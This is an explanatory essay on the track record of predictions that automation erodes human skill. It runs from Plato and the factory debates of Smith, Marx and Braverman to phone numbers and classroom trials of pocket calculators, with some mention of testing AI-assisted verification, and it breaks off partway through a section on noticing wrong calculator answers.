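# The track record of predictions that automation erodes human skill, and what it implies for AI

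## What a deskilling prediction claims and how it can be tested

Deskilling is the loss of an ability by people who once had it, or a fall in the skill that a job requires. Critics have predicted it for many tools that took over human work, including writing, factory machines, pocket calculators, autopilots, satellite navigation and search engines. They now predict it for generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. The older predictions are useful because researchers have had years, sometimes decades, to check them. But a prediction like "calculators will ruin arithmetic" is harder to check than it seems, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

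### Four claims in one warning

Telephone numbers make a convenient small case. When every call meant dialling, people learned the numbers they used most by sheer repetition, and children often learned the home number first. According to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of the habit, this began to change in the late 2000s. By 2008, 84 per cent of Americans owned a mobile phone, by 2014 about 64 per cent owned a smartphone, and the contact list took over. The usual complaint is that phones have ruined people's memory for numbers. It contains four predictions:

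- The disuse claim: people will stop practising a skill once a tool does the work.
- The loss claim: people will get worse at the task when they do it without the tool.
- The need claim: people will still need the unaided skill, for example when the tool fails or someone must check it.
- The net-harm claim: results overall will be worse with the tool than without it.

The evidence for disuse is plentiful, if rough. PCR's *BullGuard research indicates most smartphone user can only recall two numbers* describes a survey by a security-software firm in which 60 per cent of respondents saw no need to memorise phone numbers. Marist Poll quotes two more company surveys. In one, about 31 per cent of Americans say they have memorised no numbers; in the other, 73 per cent know between two and five that they use regularly. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be true of the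 same population, but both suggest that people remember few numbers.

People don't always forget what they stop using. Kaspersky Lab (2015), another security vendor, surveyed 6,000 people aged 16 and over in six European countries and found that 53 per cent could not recall their children's phone numbers and 51 per cent could not recall their workplace's. But only four in ten had forgotten the home number they had at ages 10 and 15. Many of the others had probably not dialled that number for years, though for a 16-year-old it may be the current one. The numbers people could not recall were mostly ones they acquired as adults, when they had a phone to store them, so it seems more likely that they never learned them than that they forgot them.

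There is also little sign that the underlying capacity has shrunk. *The Flynn effect for verbal and visuospatial short-term and working memory* (Wongupparaj and colleagues, 2017) pooled 1,754 samples from 43 years of memory tests. Scores for repeating strings of digits in order rose slightly with the year of publication (a correlation of 0.12), while scores for repeating them backwards fell slightly (−0.06). Most of those years came before the smartphone, so this is weak evidence about phones.

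Even if the loss is real, a written list of phone numbers can replace the human fallback (ability kept in reserve for when a tool fails). FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, tells families to write down each member's number and carry the list at all times. Its form *Family Emergency Communication Plan* explains that people may not have their phone with them, or its battery may run down. So the loss claim can be true while the need claim is false, at least for people who carry the list.

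In the BullGuard survey, 34 per cent said they had been unable to contact a loved one after losing or breaking a phone. That shows a real need, but falls well short of showing net harm. Mobile phones also let people call from the roadside, and 86 per cent of Kaspersky Lab's respondents said they now have too many numbers, addresses and handles to remember even if they wanted to. Judging net harm would require comparing the calls people couldn't make with all the calls that mobile phones made possible, and none of these surveys makes that comparison.

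Automation can also cause harm without any loss of skill. A caller who remembers her sister's new number but taps the old one because the phone offers it gets a worse result. This is automation bias, which means accepting an aid's wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag, whether or not one's own skill has declined. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses the term for over-reliance in general. The narrower sense is more useful for testing, because someone can accept an aid's bad advice and still do the task well alone.

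### Whose skill, and with or without the tool

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the tool working, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it with the tool switched off or absent. A gap between the two is not evidence that the tool has damaged the person's skill, because the gap can exist from the first use. Most people, for example, can add a long column of figures faster with a calculator on the day they buy it. Cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid such as a shopping list to reduce the mental work a task needs, does not imply damage either.

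Unassisted performance can fall in two ways. Skill decay is the decline of a learned skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling occurs when newcomers don't form an ability because a tool does the work people used to learn it from. Tsim and colleagues add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed ability that looks like a real one. Following experienced workers before and after a tool arrives can reveal decay but not never-skilling, because the people at risk of never-skilling had not yet started when the tool arrived.

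Skill can describe a job or a population as well as an individual, and the three can change independently. If a screen lists the fifty extensions that an office receptionist once had to know by heart, the job requires less skill, even if the receptionist never forgets an extension. The share of a population that knows numbers by heart can fall without anybody forgetting them, simply because older people die and younger ones never learned. Individuals can also get rusty while the population improves, if the tool draws more people into the activity. A study of one person's memory is therefore weak evidence of a change in what employers demand, and vice versa.

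### How fast unused skills fade

The step from disuse to loss assumes that skills fade without practice. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1900s and found that skills generally do fade. The standard reference is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Arthur and colleagues published in 1998. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation by Tatel (2023), describes its design and results. Arthur and colleagues collected 189 data points from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without using the skill. They expressed each change in standard deviations. A change of −1 means that someone in the middle of the group at the end of training has dropped to about the 16th percentile of that group's end-of-training scores.

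Tatel gives these averages for the 178 data points in the main analysis:

| Time unused | Data points | Average change (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

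(Elsewhere in the dissertation, Tatel gives slightly different figures for the two ends, −0.01 and −1.40.) Longer gaps were associated with larger losses (a correlation of 0.51), but this is not a smooth forgetting curve, because each row pools different experiments on different tasks. About half the data points come from tests within a week and only 2 per cent from tests after more than a year, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of using a tool for a decade.

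The mix of tasks explains some of the unevenness in the results. Arthur and colleagues included memorised material such as nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated their analysis on studies from the same era but kept only procedural skills, meaning learned actions with a physical component. Compared with the original analysis, the loss in accuracy within a week shrank almost to zero (−0.13), while the loss after a year was larger (−2.51).

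The journal version of Tatel's work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled a much bigger literature of 1,344 results from 457 reports. People lost 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 on measures of speed or of both together. They had lost half of what training had added after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. The loss after workplace training looks smaller. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) found an average loss of 0.38 across 111 effects, with no clear linear relation to time, but none of its gaps was longer than 180 days.

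Even the larger estimates may be too low. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Tatel suspects that people often relearn the skill during the test itself. If a golfer misses the first putt badly and sinks the next nine, an average over ten putts hides the miss.

Which skills fade fastest is only partly settled. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (−1.02) than in speed (−0.33). Researchers disagree about whether people lose fixed procedures, such as stripping a rifle, faster than continuous control, such as keeping a sight on a moving target. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of retention research, describes a 1972 simulation of space flight in which procedures degraded badly after one month while continuous control held up fairly well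 for three. A 1960 study of instrument flying also found that procedures degraded more. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with losses of −0.71 for fixed procedures and −1.04 for continuous control, which they attributed to most of their continuous tasks also being cognitive. Tatel found no difference in accuracy between the two. In a 1976 review that Gawron quotes, Prophet says the difference disappears after accounting for how well organised the task is, which would explain the disagreement. In Tatel's data, complex tasks tended to fade more slowly than simple ones.

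Gawron cites several reviews that found the level reached in training to be the best predictor of later performance. Prophet concluded, however, that the amount people forget depends mostly on time and hardly at all on how skilled they were to begin with, so experts stay ahead only because they began ahead. But a 1968 study of simulated space missions found that a group with 60 practice trials lost twice as much as a group with 120. Arthur and colleagues could not resolve this disagreement, because 87 per cent of the studies they reviewed did not report how far participants had practised beyond mastery.

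Refresher practice helps preserve accuracy. Tatel found that accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month when participants had occasional chances to use the skill during the gap, but there was no clear benefit for speed. People also relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. A 1972 review quoted by Gawron reported that retraining took fewer than half as many trials as the original training. This matters more for the need claim than for the loss claim, because a rusty skill may be good enough for someone with a week to brush up but useless to someone who has to start chest compressions now.

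These rates are only a rough guide to the effects of tools. In many of the experiments, novices trained for hours or weeks and then stopped practicing entirely. People who use a new tool often have far more experience and still do the task by hand now and then.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the loss claim requires a specific skill, a specific group of people, a baseline or comparison group, a measure of performance with the tool off, and a set date. "Phones are ruining our memory" has none of these. A testable version might be that by 2030, adults who grew up with smartphones will need more repetitions to learn ten new numbers than people of the same age needed in an earlier test.

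*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a full test design for AI tools that help people judge whether online claims are true. Participants take a baseline test and are then randomly assigned to practise with AI, practise without it or do something unrelated. After a set delay, for example 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI. Reusing the old claims would test memory, and the delay keeps a passing effect from being mistaken for a lasting one. However, a week is too short to establish whether an effect lasts for months or years.

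Trattner distinguishes two easily confused quantities. The tool-removal cost is the difference the tool makes to current performance. The epistemic transfer effect is the difference that earlier practice with the tool makes to later unassisted performance, compared with some other use of the time. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI later score 70 per cent unassisted, as do people who practised without it, while people who did not practise score 60. Having the AI available adds 20 points. Someone who saw only the 20-point drop when the AI was switched off might report deskilling, even though the AI users later did as well unassisted as those who had practised without it.

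The comparison group also determines what a bad result means. If the AI users score below people who practised by hand, they have missed some learning. Showing that they are worse than they used to be requires their scores on an earlier test of comparable difficulty. A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that the tool is harmless, because the study may have been too small to detect the harm.

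The other claims need different evidence. Disuse can be tested with records of how often people practise, need with cases where the tool failed or erred, and net harm by comparing overall results with and without the tool. Each claim about each tool can then receive one of four scores.

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Supported | Reasonably fair tests mostly agree with the prediction |
| Mixed | Good evidence points both ways, or the effect appears only for some people or some parts of the skill |
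| Unsupported | Tests that could have found the effect did not find it |
| Untested | Nobody has run a test that could settle the matter |

The complaint about telephone numbers does moderately well on this scale. The evidence supports the claim of disuse. It is mixed on loss, because many people don't know the newer numbers but nobody has shown that they couldn't learn them. It is also mixed on need, because the stranded callers needed numbers they didn't remember, but a wallet card could have supplied them. The claim of net harm is untested.

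Adding up such scores across tools does not give a success rate for warnings in general, because the warnings available for scoring are not a random sample. They are the ones people remembered, perhaps because they came true, because they now look foolish, or because somebody famous made them. This selection could make the calculated rate too high or too low.

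## Writing and factory machines: warnings from Plato to Braverman

The best-known early warning of this kind concerns writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers his invention of letters to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful "because they will not practice their memory", and that readers will seem to know a great deal while understanding little.

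Thamus makes a loss claim, that writing will make people forgetful, and bases it on a disuse claim, that they will stop practising their memory. No one measured Greek memories before the alphabet arrived, some four centuries before Plato wrote, but researchers can test both claims by comparing people who read with people from the same society who don't. They can also test whether readers overestimate what they know, as psychologists have done with people who use search engines. Whether knowledge from a book counts as wisdom depends on what wisdom is, so a memory test can't settle it.

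Epic singers are the usual example of what memory can do without writing. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who could not read but could perform songs thousands of lines long. Lord reported in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that singers who insisted they had repeated a song word for word had changed it. They were rebuilding a familiar story from stock phrases, which takes great skill but isn't evidence that people without writing remember exact words better.

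In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole made a more direct comparison among the Vai people of Liberia. Some Vai could not read, some read a local script learned outside school, some had studied the Qur'an in Arabic, and some had learned English at school. Literacy had no general effect on memory. Those who had studied the Qur'an did better at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time, which is close to how they had memorised the text. This suggests that Thamus was right about the value of practice but wrong to assume that readers would give it up. The test is modest because the Vai used their own script mainly for letters and records, and probably relied on it less than an office worker relies on notes.

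### Smith, Ure and Marx on the factory worker

In *Education of Workers*, a passage from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith worried about the mind as a whole. He thought that people form their understanding mainly through their daily work. As the division of labour advances, most workers perform only one or two simple operations. They meet no difficulties, so they lose the habit of solving them and become about "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can be. Smith thought they gained dexterity at their own task at the expense of everything else.

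He also said this would happen "unless government takes some pains to prevent it", and he recommended cheap parish schools that taught reading, writing and accounts, with some geometry and mechanics. This condition makes the prediction hard to refute, since a workforce might be educated only because somebody had followed his advice. In *Skilling and deskilling*, a review that compares the classical economists' views with the historical evidence, Brugger and Gehrke (2018) count the strong rise in English literacy between 1710 and 1790 against him. But Smith noted that children could learn to read before they started work, so literacy is weak evidence of how the work then affected them.

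Two centuries later, Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler ran a better test by interviewing American men in 1964 and again in 1974. They found that men in more complex jobs later showed more intellectual flexibility, even after allowing for how flexible they had been at the start. The effect was modest compared with how stable the trait was. Smith seems to have been right about the direction of the effect but to have overestimated its size.

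By the 1830s the argument had moved from the division of labour to machines. In *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* (1835), Andrew Ure predicted deskilling and welcomed it. He wrote that skilled workers were expensive and tended to be "self-willed and intractable", so manufacturers should replace hand skill with machinery. He expected skilled workers to be replaced eventually by people who merely watched machines. He cited a factory owner near Stockport who expected the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, to save £50 a week by replacing nearly forty male spinners, each paid about 25 shillings.

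In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx quoted Ure at length and accepted much of his factual account. Marx argued that the worker's skill "passes over to the machine", which makes the worker easy to replace and therefore easy to control. He quoted factory owners who told their workers that a common labourer could learn the job in six months. His main example of harm was the English hand-loom weavers, whose trade died out over several decades while some of them starved. Marx blamed the way owners used machines more than the machines themselves.

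Marx also expected modern industry to need more versatile workers eventually, because it kept changing its methods. *Marx machines and skill*, a later essay on his theory, argues that he may have expected skill to rise in the long run. If so, he was predicting only a temporary fall in skill, and many of his followers have misread him.

The mathematician Charles Babbage objected that the pessimists looked only at the worker operating the machine. People also have to design, build and maintain the machine, which often takes more skill than the old method did. The effect on skill is hard to settle even for a single machine, such as the self-acting mule. According to sources that Brugger and Gehrke cite, the economic historian Robert Allen thinks the mule eliminated the high-wage spinners' jobs, while William Lazonick found that it increased child labour but also raised demand for skilled spinners.

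### Braverman's argument

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) turned these ideas into a general theory of twentieth-century work. Braverman had been a metalworker before he went into publishing. He mainly criticised scientific management, the programme of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who wanted managers to study each job and prescribe exactly how to do it.

In Braverman's argument, a craftsman knows how to make the whole product and decides how to go about it. Managers study that knowledge, write it down and move the decisions into a planning office. The Next Layer's review of Braverman's book, *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, describes this as turning craft knowledge into management knowledge. Workers then carry out instructions, a division Braverman called the separation of conception from execution.

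Once managers control the plan, they can break the job into small tasks and give each task to a different person. This saves money even if nobody works faster, because the employer no longer pays a skilled wage for work that doesn't need skill. Braverman took this point from Babbage. Suppose a cabinet takes ten hours to make and only two of those hours require a craftsman. At £20 an hour, a craftsman who does all the work costs £200. If the craftsman works only those two hours and someone paid £10 an hour does the other eight, the cost falls to £120.

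The last step of the argument is that workers who perform one simple task are easy to replace, so they have little bargaining power, and few of them ever learn the whole trade. Braverman concluded that capitalism "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist" (quoted in Links' *The raw material of exploitation*), though he allowed that it also creates new skills and occupations to suit its needs.

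Critics replied that employers want profit, and that controlling workers is only one way to get it. A profit-seeking firm may train its workers and give them more discretion if that makes more money. Whether Braverman's theory holds is therefore an empirical question about how often employers chose to simplify jobs instead.

### How a craft can lose skill while the workforce gains it

Much of the dispute comes from people measuring different things. Take, as an example, an invented town with 100 workers, where skill is measured in years of training. Before mechanisation, 40 of them weave by hand. Afterwards, 20 people mind power looms, and the new industry has created jobs for engineers and clerks.

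| Work | Workers before | Training before | Workers after | Training after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaving | 40 | 5 years | 20 | 1 year |
| Labouring | 50 | 1 year | 40 | 1 year |
| Engineering and office work | 10 | 7 years | 40 | 7 years |
| Whole town | 100 | 3.2 years on average | 100 | 3.4 years on average |

Weaving has lost four-fifths of its skill, but the average job in the town requires slightly more skill than before. The simpler weaving jobs alone would have cut the average skill requirement by 1.6 years, but the shift of 30 jobs into engineering and offices added 1.8 years. A study of the weaving shed and a study of the whole town would therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both would be right.

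The average also doesn't show who gained. The new engineers may not be the former weavers, and Babbage himself observed that people who lost their jobs to machines were often unqualified for the new ones. As with the receptionist and the list of extensions, all of this can happen without any weaver forgetting anything.

A third researcher might give every job title a fixed skill score. Weavers would count as having five years' training both before and after, and the average would appear to rise from 3.2 to 4.2. This method counts moves between occupations but misses changes within them. Historians often have to use it because old records list a man's trade but rarely describe the work he did.

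### What the English records show

*Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (de Pleijt and Weisdorf, 2015) is the most detailed study of this kind. It uses the occupations of over 30,000 men, each counted once, recorded in the church registers of 26 English parishes between 1550 and 1850. De Pleijt and Weisdorf used a standard scheme to sort the job titles into four skill levels, based on the education and training each job required. The share of men in unskilled jobs rose from about 20 per cent until 1700 to 39 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century. Most of the change was among manual workers, where the medium-skilled share fell from 43 to 31 per cent after 1700.

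The unskilled share of male workers also rose nationally, but by less. By the same scheme, it was 29 per cent in 1688, 31 per cent in about 1710 and 42 per cent in 1841.

De Pleijt and Weisdorf took the jump from 20 to 39 per cent as evidence, in a 2014 draft, that the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for skill on average, but the later version of their paper casts doubt on whether factories caused it. In mainly agricultural parishes, the chance that a man held an unskilled job rose by about 30 percentage points between the late sixteenth century and the early nineteenth. In industrial parishes it rose by 5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The unskilled share in Lancashire, the heart of the cotton industry, went from 11 per cent in about 1725 to 10 per cent in about 1812, although in neighbouring Cheshire it doubled from 17 to 34 per cent.

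The timing is awkward for the factory explanation too. Clergy recorded an occupation for only 13 per cent of men in the late sixteenth century, against 69 per cent in the early nineteenth. If they first wrote down the respectable trades and only later bothered with labourers, the workforce would seem to lose skill when only the record-keeping had changed. De Pleijt and Weisdorf therefore reran the analysis on eight parishes, using only years in which at least 95 per cent of the men had a recorded occupation. The chance of holding an unskilled job still rose, by about 22 points over the whole period, but about 17 of those points had appeared by the late seventeenth century, long before the first cotton mills. (Different parishes met the 95 per cent standard in different years, so this dating is uncertain.)

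Farming explains part of the early rise. In Gainsborough, a market town in Lincolnshire, small farmers nearly disappeared between 1600 and 1750, and larger farmers and hired hands took their place. Banbury offers some support for the factory story. The unskilled share of its manufacturing workers rose from about 2 to 12 per cent between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, but the medium-skilled share stayed at about 60 per cent.

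A better test of machinery compares places that had more of it with places that had less. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* describes such a comparison by de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Weisdorf, who classified more than 2.6 million English male workers by skill. In the resulting paper, they found that counties with more steam engines by 1800 had a larger share of skilled workers, but lower literacy and school enrolment. Like the parish study, theirs relied on job titles, so it could not detect whether the work within a trade became simpler.

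Other indicators disagree. Brugger and Gehrke report that in most of the late-eighteenth-century patents in one study, the inventors promised to reduce the need for skill. But a patent doesn't show that anybody used the machine. Estimates of the extra pay that skilled workers earned in nineteenth-century England rise, fall or show no trend, depending on the historian. One study of loom weavers found that they learned a great deal on the job and that the skilled ones earned far more, which conflicts with the factory owners' boast about six months' training. Brugger and Gehrke conclude that industrialisation polarised work, simplifying many jobs while creating a smaller number of highly skilled ones.

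Whatever the trend, Ure's forecast that machine-watchers would replace skilled labour had not come true a generation later. Brugger and Gehrke quote contemporary figures for England and Wales in 1867 that list 1.1 million high-skilled workers, 3.8 million low-skilled and 2.8 million unskilled, which puts the unskilled at about 36 per cent of the total.

### From automated plants to computers

In the 1950s, James Bright of Harvard Business School studied 13 unusually automated American plants and ranked their machinery on a 17-level scale, from hand work to machines that anticipated what was needed and adjusted themselves. The skill required of operators rose during the early stages of mechanisation and then fell, because at higher levels machines replaced the operators' judgement as well as their effort. Braverman used these results as evidence that automation erodes skill. They are good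 evidence about operators, but 13 advanced plants can't show what was happening to the workforce as a whole.

Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, found that conclusions about skill depended on the method of study. Studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change, while case studies showed sharp rises in some places and sharp falls in others. We would expect this pattern if the invented town is typical. Spenner also recommended separating the complexity of a job from the worker's control over it, since one can fall without the other. When he reviewed the American evidence again in 1988, studies usually found a modest rise in skill. Paul Attewell, in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), was also sceptical of a general decline.

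However, these reviews don't show that machines raised skill. Only one of the studies on technology and skill in Spenner's 1988 review measured technology. The rest tracked jobs over time, while schooling, union strength and the mix of industries were also changing.

The case for deskilling is strongest in particular trades. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, studied American printers from 1931 to 1978. Printers had long been the model of skilled manual workers, with strong unions and control over their own work. As profits fell after the Second World War, large firms introduced computerised typesetting and other new technology that broke up the craft. The trend in skill can also reverse within one industry. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, a study of American communications firms, found that jobs became more skilled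 between 1950 and 1980 and then started to become less skilled.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained much of this variation in 2003 by looking at tasks instead of whole jobs. They combined official ratings of what American jobs involved with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Where computers spread, people did less routine work and more problem-solving and communication. Routine work here means work that follows explicit rules, whether on an assembly line or in an accounts office. The shift happened within occupations as well as between them, so computers were both changing jobs and replacing them.

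A rise in average skill does little for workers whose trade was the routine part of the work. VoxEU's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* notes that many production workers spent several years in poorly paid apprenticeships to acquire skills whose market value may have fallen. The related paper of the same title warns that a common measure of demand for skill, the share of wages paid to white-collar staff, can hide large differences among manual workers.

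### Scoring the warnings

For Marx and Braverman, the loss column below refers to the skill that jobs require. For Thamus and Smith, it refers to people's abilities.

| Warning | Disuse | Loss | Need | Net harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thamus on writing | Mixed | Unsupported | Untested | Untested |
| Smith on repetitive work | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Not claimed |
| Marx on factory machines | Supported | Mixed | Not claimed | Mixed |
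| Braverman on management and machines | Mixed | Mixed | Not claimed | Untested |

The score for Thamus on loss depends heavily on the Vai comparison, and a study of heavier users of writing could change it. Smith thought the division of labour made society richer and that schools could prevent the damage, so he did not predict net harm. Marx scores well on disuse because the power loom ended hand weaving as a mass occupation. His score for net harm is mixed because the weavers were left in misery but everyone else could buy cheap cloth. Braverman's claim about loss holds for printers and operators in the most automated plants, but not for the average American job.

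Neither Marx nor Braverman argued that factories would need the old craft skills as a backup. When a power loom broke down, the mill could leave it idle until a mechanic repaired it.

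## Pocket calculators and arithmetic

Unlike Marx and Braverman, opponents of the pocket calculator thought that people would still need the skill the machine replaced. Calculator prices fell quickly in the mid-1970s, and American researchers soon tested the opponents' warning by giving calculators to some classes but not others and comparing the pupils' arithmetic.

### What opponents feared and what the experts recommended

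In Britain, the mathematician W. H. Cockcroft chaired a government inquiry into mathematics teaching, and many of the people who wrote to it mentioned calculators. *Mathematics counts* (Cockcroft, 1982), the inquiry's report, quotes one who wanted them "limited to higher education" and another who wanted children to learn by "using one's loaf and not a calculator". The common fear was that children who used calculators too early would never become fluent at calculating or know their basic number facts by heart. This is a prediction of never-skilling, since young children have little arithmetic skill to lose.

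Complaints about children's arithmetic are much older than calculators. Cockcroft quotes a school inspector who reported "worse results than ever before" in 1876, and a 1925 government report that said employers were surprised that young people couldn't do simple sums. A complaint that standards have slipped since calculators arrived is therefore poor evidence on its own.

In April 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main association of American mathematics teachers, recommended that schools take "full advantage of the power of calculators and computers" at every age. Some elementary schools still resisted, according to *Lets Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986), an article for teachers in Alberta.

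Cockcroft's committee was more guarded. It wanted children to know their addition facts up to 10 + 10 and their tables up to 10 × 10, and to use them for simple sums in their heads and on paper. It thought most secondary pupils should be able to multiply by whole numbers up to 100, and divide by numbers up to 10, without a calculator. But it saw no point in practising long division on paper, and suspected that many adults who had learned the method couldn't explain why it worked. It also wanted calculators to replace logarithm tables, and every secondary school to have enough calculators by 1985. Examiners, it said, should assume that every candidate had one, though they might ban calculators from certain papers to check that pupils could do simple sums without them.

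Some educators expected a bigger change. *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin, 1997) describes two influential English articles from the late 1970s that predicted more mental arithmetic and the decline, perhaps the disappearance, of the standard written methods.

Calculators changed classrooms much less than either side expected. An international study at the start of the 1980s found that they had made a negligible difference to mathematics teaching in the 19 participating school systems. Ten years later an English educator called them "a failed revolution", meaning that the revolution had never taken place. In surveys, many teachers and pupils said that using a calculator was cheating or would weaken number skills. The limited use of calculators makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because they can't do much harm to skills if pupils rarely use them.

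### What the classroom trials found

*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviewed 34 early studies. The typical study compared classes that used calculators in mathematics lessons with classes that did not, testing both before and after. The calculator classes tended to do better at computation, especially if they could use calculators in the final test, but there was little sign that they understood the concepts better.

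Two larger meta-analyses followed, both covering pupils below college level. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. Dessart supervised the dissertation that Ellington's work grew out of, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), so the two analyses were not entirely independent.

*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), written for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, sets out the results side by side. The table gives the calculator classes' average advantage in standard deviations.

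| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation, no calculator in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculator allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Only the first row shows how well pupils calculate unaided, so only that row bears on the claim that calculators erode skill. Hembree and Dessart's figure, from 57 studies, would put the average pupil taught with calculators at about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. Ellington's figure, from 14 studies, amounts to no difference. When calculators are allowed in the test, Hembree and Dessart's average pupil rises to about the 74th percentile, but much of that advantage may come from using the calculator during the test.

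The exception was Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten. Across seven studies, the calculator classes scored 0.15 standard deviations below the comparison classes when tested without calculators, enough to move the average pupil to about the 44th percentile. Low attainers also did slightly worse (−0.11), but that result was not statistically significant. American schools generally expected children to master their multiplication tables in Grade 4, so never-skilling would be most likely to show up then. But seven studies are not many, and checking enough grades separately will eventually turn up a bad result by chance.

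How pupils use calculators may matter as well as their age. Hodgen and colleagues describe a long-running English study in which primary pupils did worse if they could use calculators rarely or on most days. They also report an analysis of international tests from 2007. In Year 5 (ages nine and ten), pupils did worse in countries with unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. In Year 9 (ages 13 and 14), pupils in the unrestricted countries did better than those in countries with a ban. These are correlations, and countries differ in much besides calculator policy. From all this, Hodgen and colleagues concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic, but that primary pupils should not use them every day. They rated the evidence as strong, though neither meta-analysis includes a trial from after 2002.

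### Why the public warning was broader

The trials mostly lasted weeks or months, and most of those in Ellington's review tested pupils immediately afterwards. Too few tested them again later to show whether the results lasted. The public warning was about people who would grow up with calculators and use them for the rest of their lives. A classroom trial can't detect skill decay in a 45-year-old who last multiplied on paper at school.

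Schools also went on teaching written and mental arithmetic during the trials. An early American review that Foxman and Duffin cite found that calculators did no harm to written calculation as long as pupils had learned the basics first. But if schools stopped teaching the basics because pupils had calculators, pupils could lose the skill even if using a calculator did no harm in itself. Researchers cannot detect that effect in a trial that gives both groups the same arithmetic lessons.

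From 1986, the Calculator-Aware Number project in England gave children calculators to explore from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods. Teachers instead taught them to break numbers up and work in their heads, so a child might turn 456 × 3 into 1,200 + 150 + 18. Hodgen and colleagues report a follow-up in which pupils who had used calculators throughout primary school were more fluent at arithmetic than a control group and understood it better. They also used calculators less often and mental methods more often.

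This is good evidence that children can do without the standard written methods, but not that they can do without arithmetic teaching, because the project put a lot of effort into mental calculation. The schools had also agreed to take part and received support that other schools would not get. An Australian project with control groups had very similar results, but it also covered a limited number of schools.

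### Has unaided arithmetic declined?

There is little long-run evidence on students' arithmetic skills. In the United States, Loveless, writing for the Brookings Institution think tank, complained that the long-running national test did not report computation separately, and that the main national test and most state tests did not assess it. This left the public "in the dark" about whether students could compute accurately.

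University students provide the clearest sign of a decline. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie report in *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* that students' efficiency (speed and accuracy together) at problems such as 34 + 17 or 456 × 3 fell by 25 to 40 per cent over 20 years. The studies they cite come from Canada and Northern Ireland. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* reports that Canadian students educated in the 1990s were 20 per cent less fluent than those educated in the 1980s. In University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students*, a psychologist says that some new students struggled to add three two-digit numbers.

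Calculators are a plausible cause of the fall, but nobody has shown that they caused it. Universities admitted a larger share of young people over these decades, so their students may have become a less select group, and schools also changed how they taught mathematics. The fall is consistent with a slow spread of calculators through schools, but equally consistent with a slow decline in drill.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. HealthDay's *Go Figure* describes an experiment in which students educated in China, where younger pupils rarely used calculators, did mental arithmetic faster than students educated in Canada, though both groups got the right answers. The Chinese students may simply have practised more. In a 1991 international comparison that Foxman and Duffin discuss, Korea and Switzerland kept calculators out of lessons until late in secondary school and scored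 well, while England and the United States allowed calculators more freely and scored poorly on number. But France and the former Soviet Union did not ban calculators and also did well.

England's own record is no easier to interpret. Pupils' scores on number questions fell between 1982 and 1987, as calculators spread through schools, while scores on some other topics, such as probability, rose. But the pupils who scored highest on number tended to have more experience with calculators, perhaps because richer families were more likely to own a calculator. England had also scored poorly on number in 1981, before most schools had calculators.

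### Whether people notice a wrong answer

A person with a calculator may still need some arithmetic to catch mistakes. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested this in three experiments with 482 American undergraduates, using an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers to certain questions. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if the student entered the right answer despite the display or redid the calculation.

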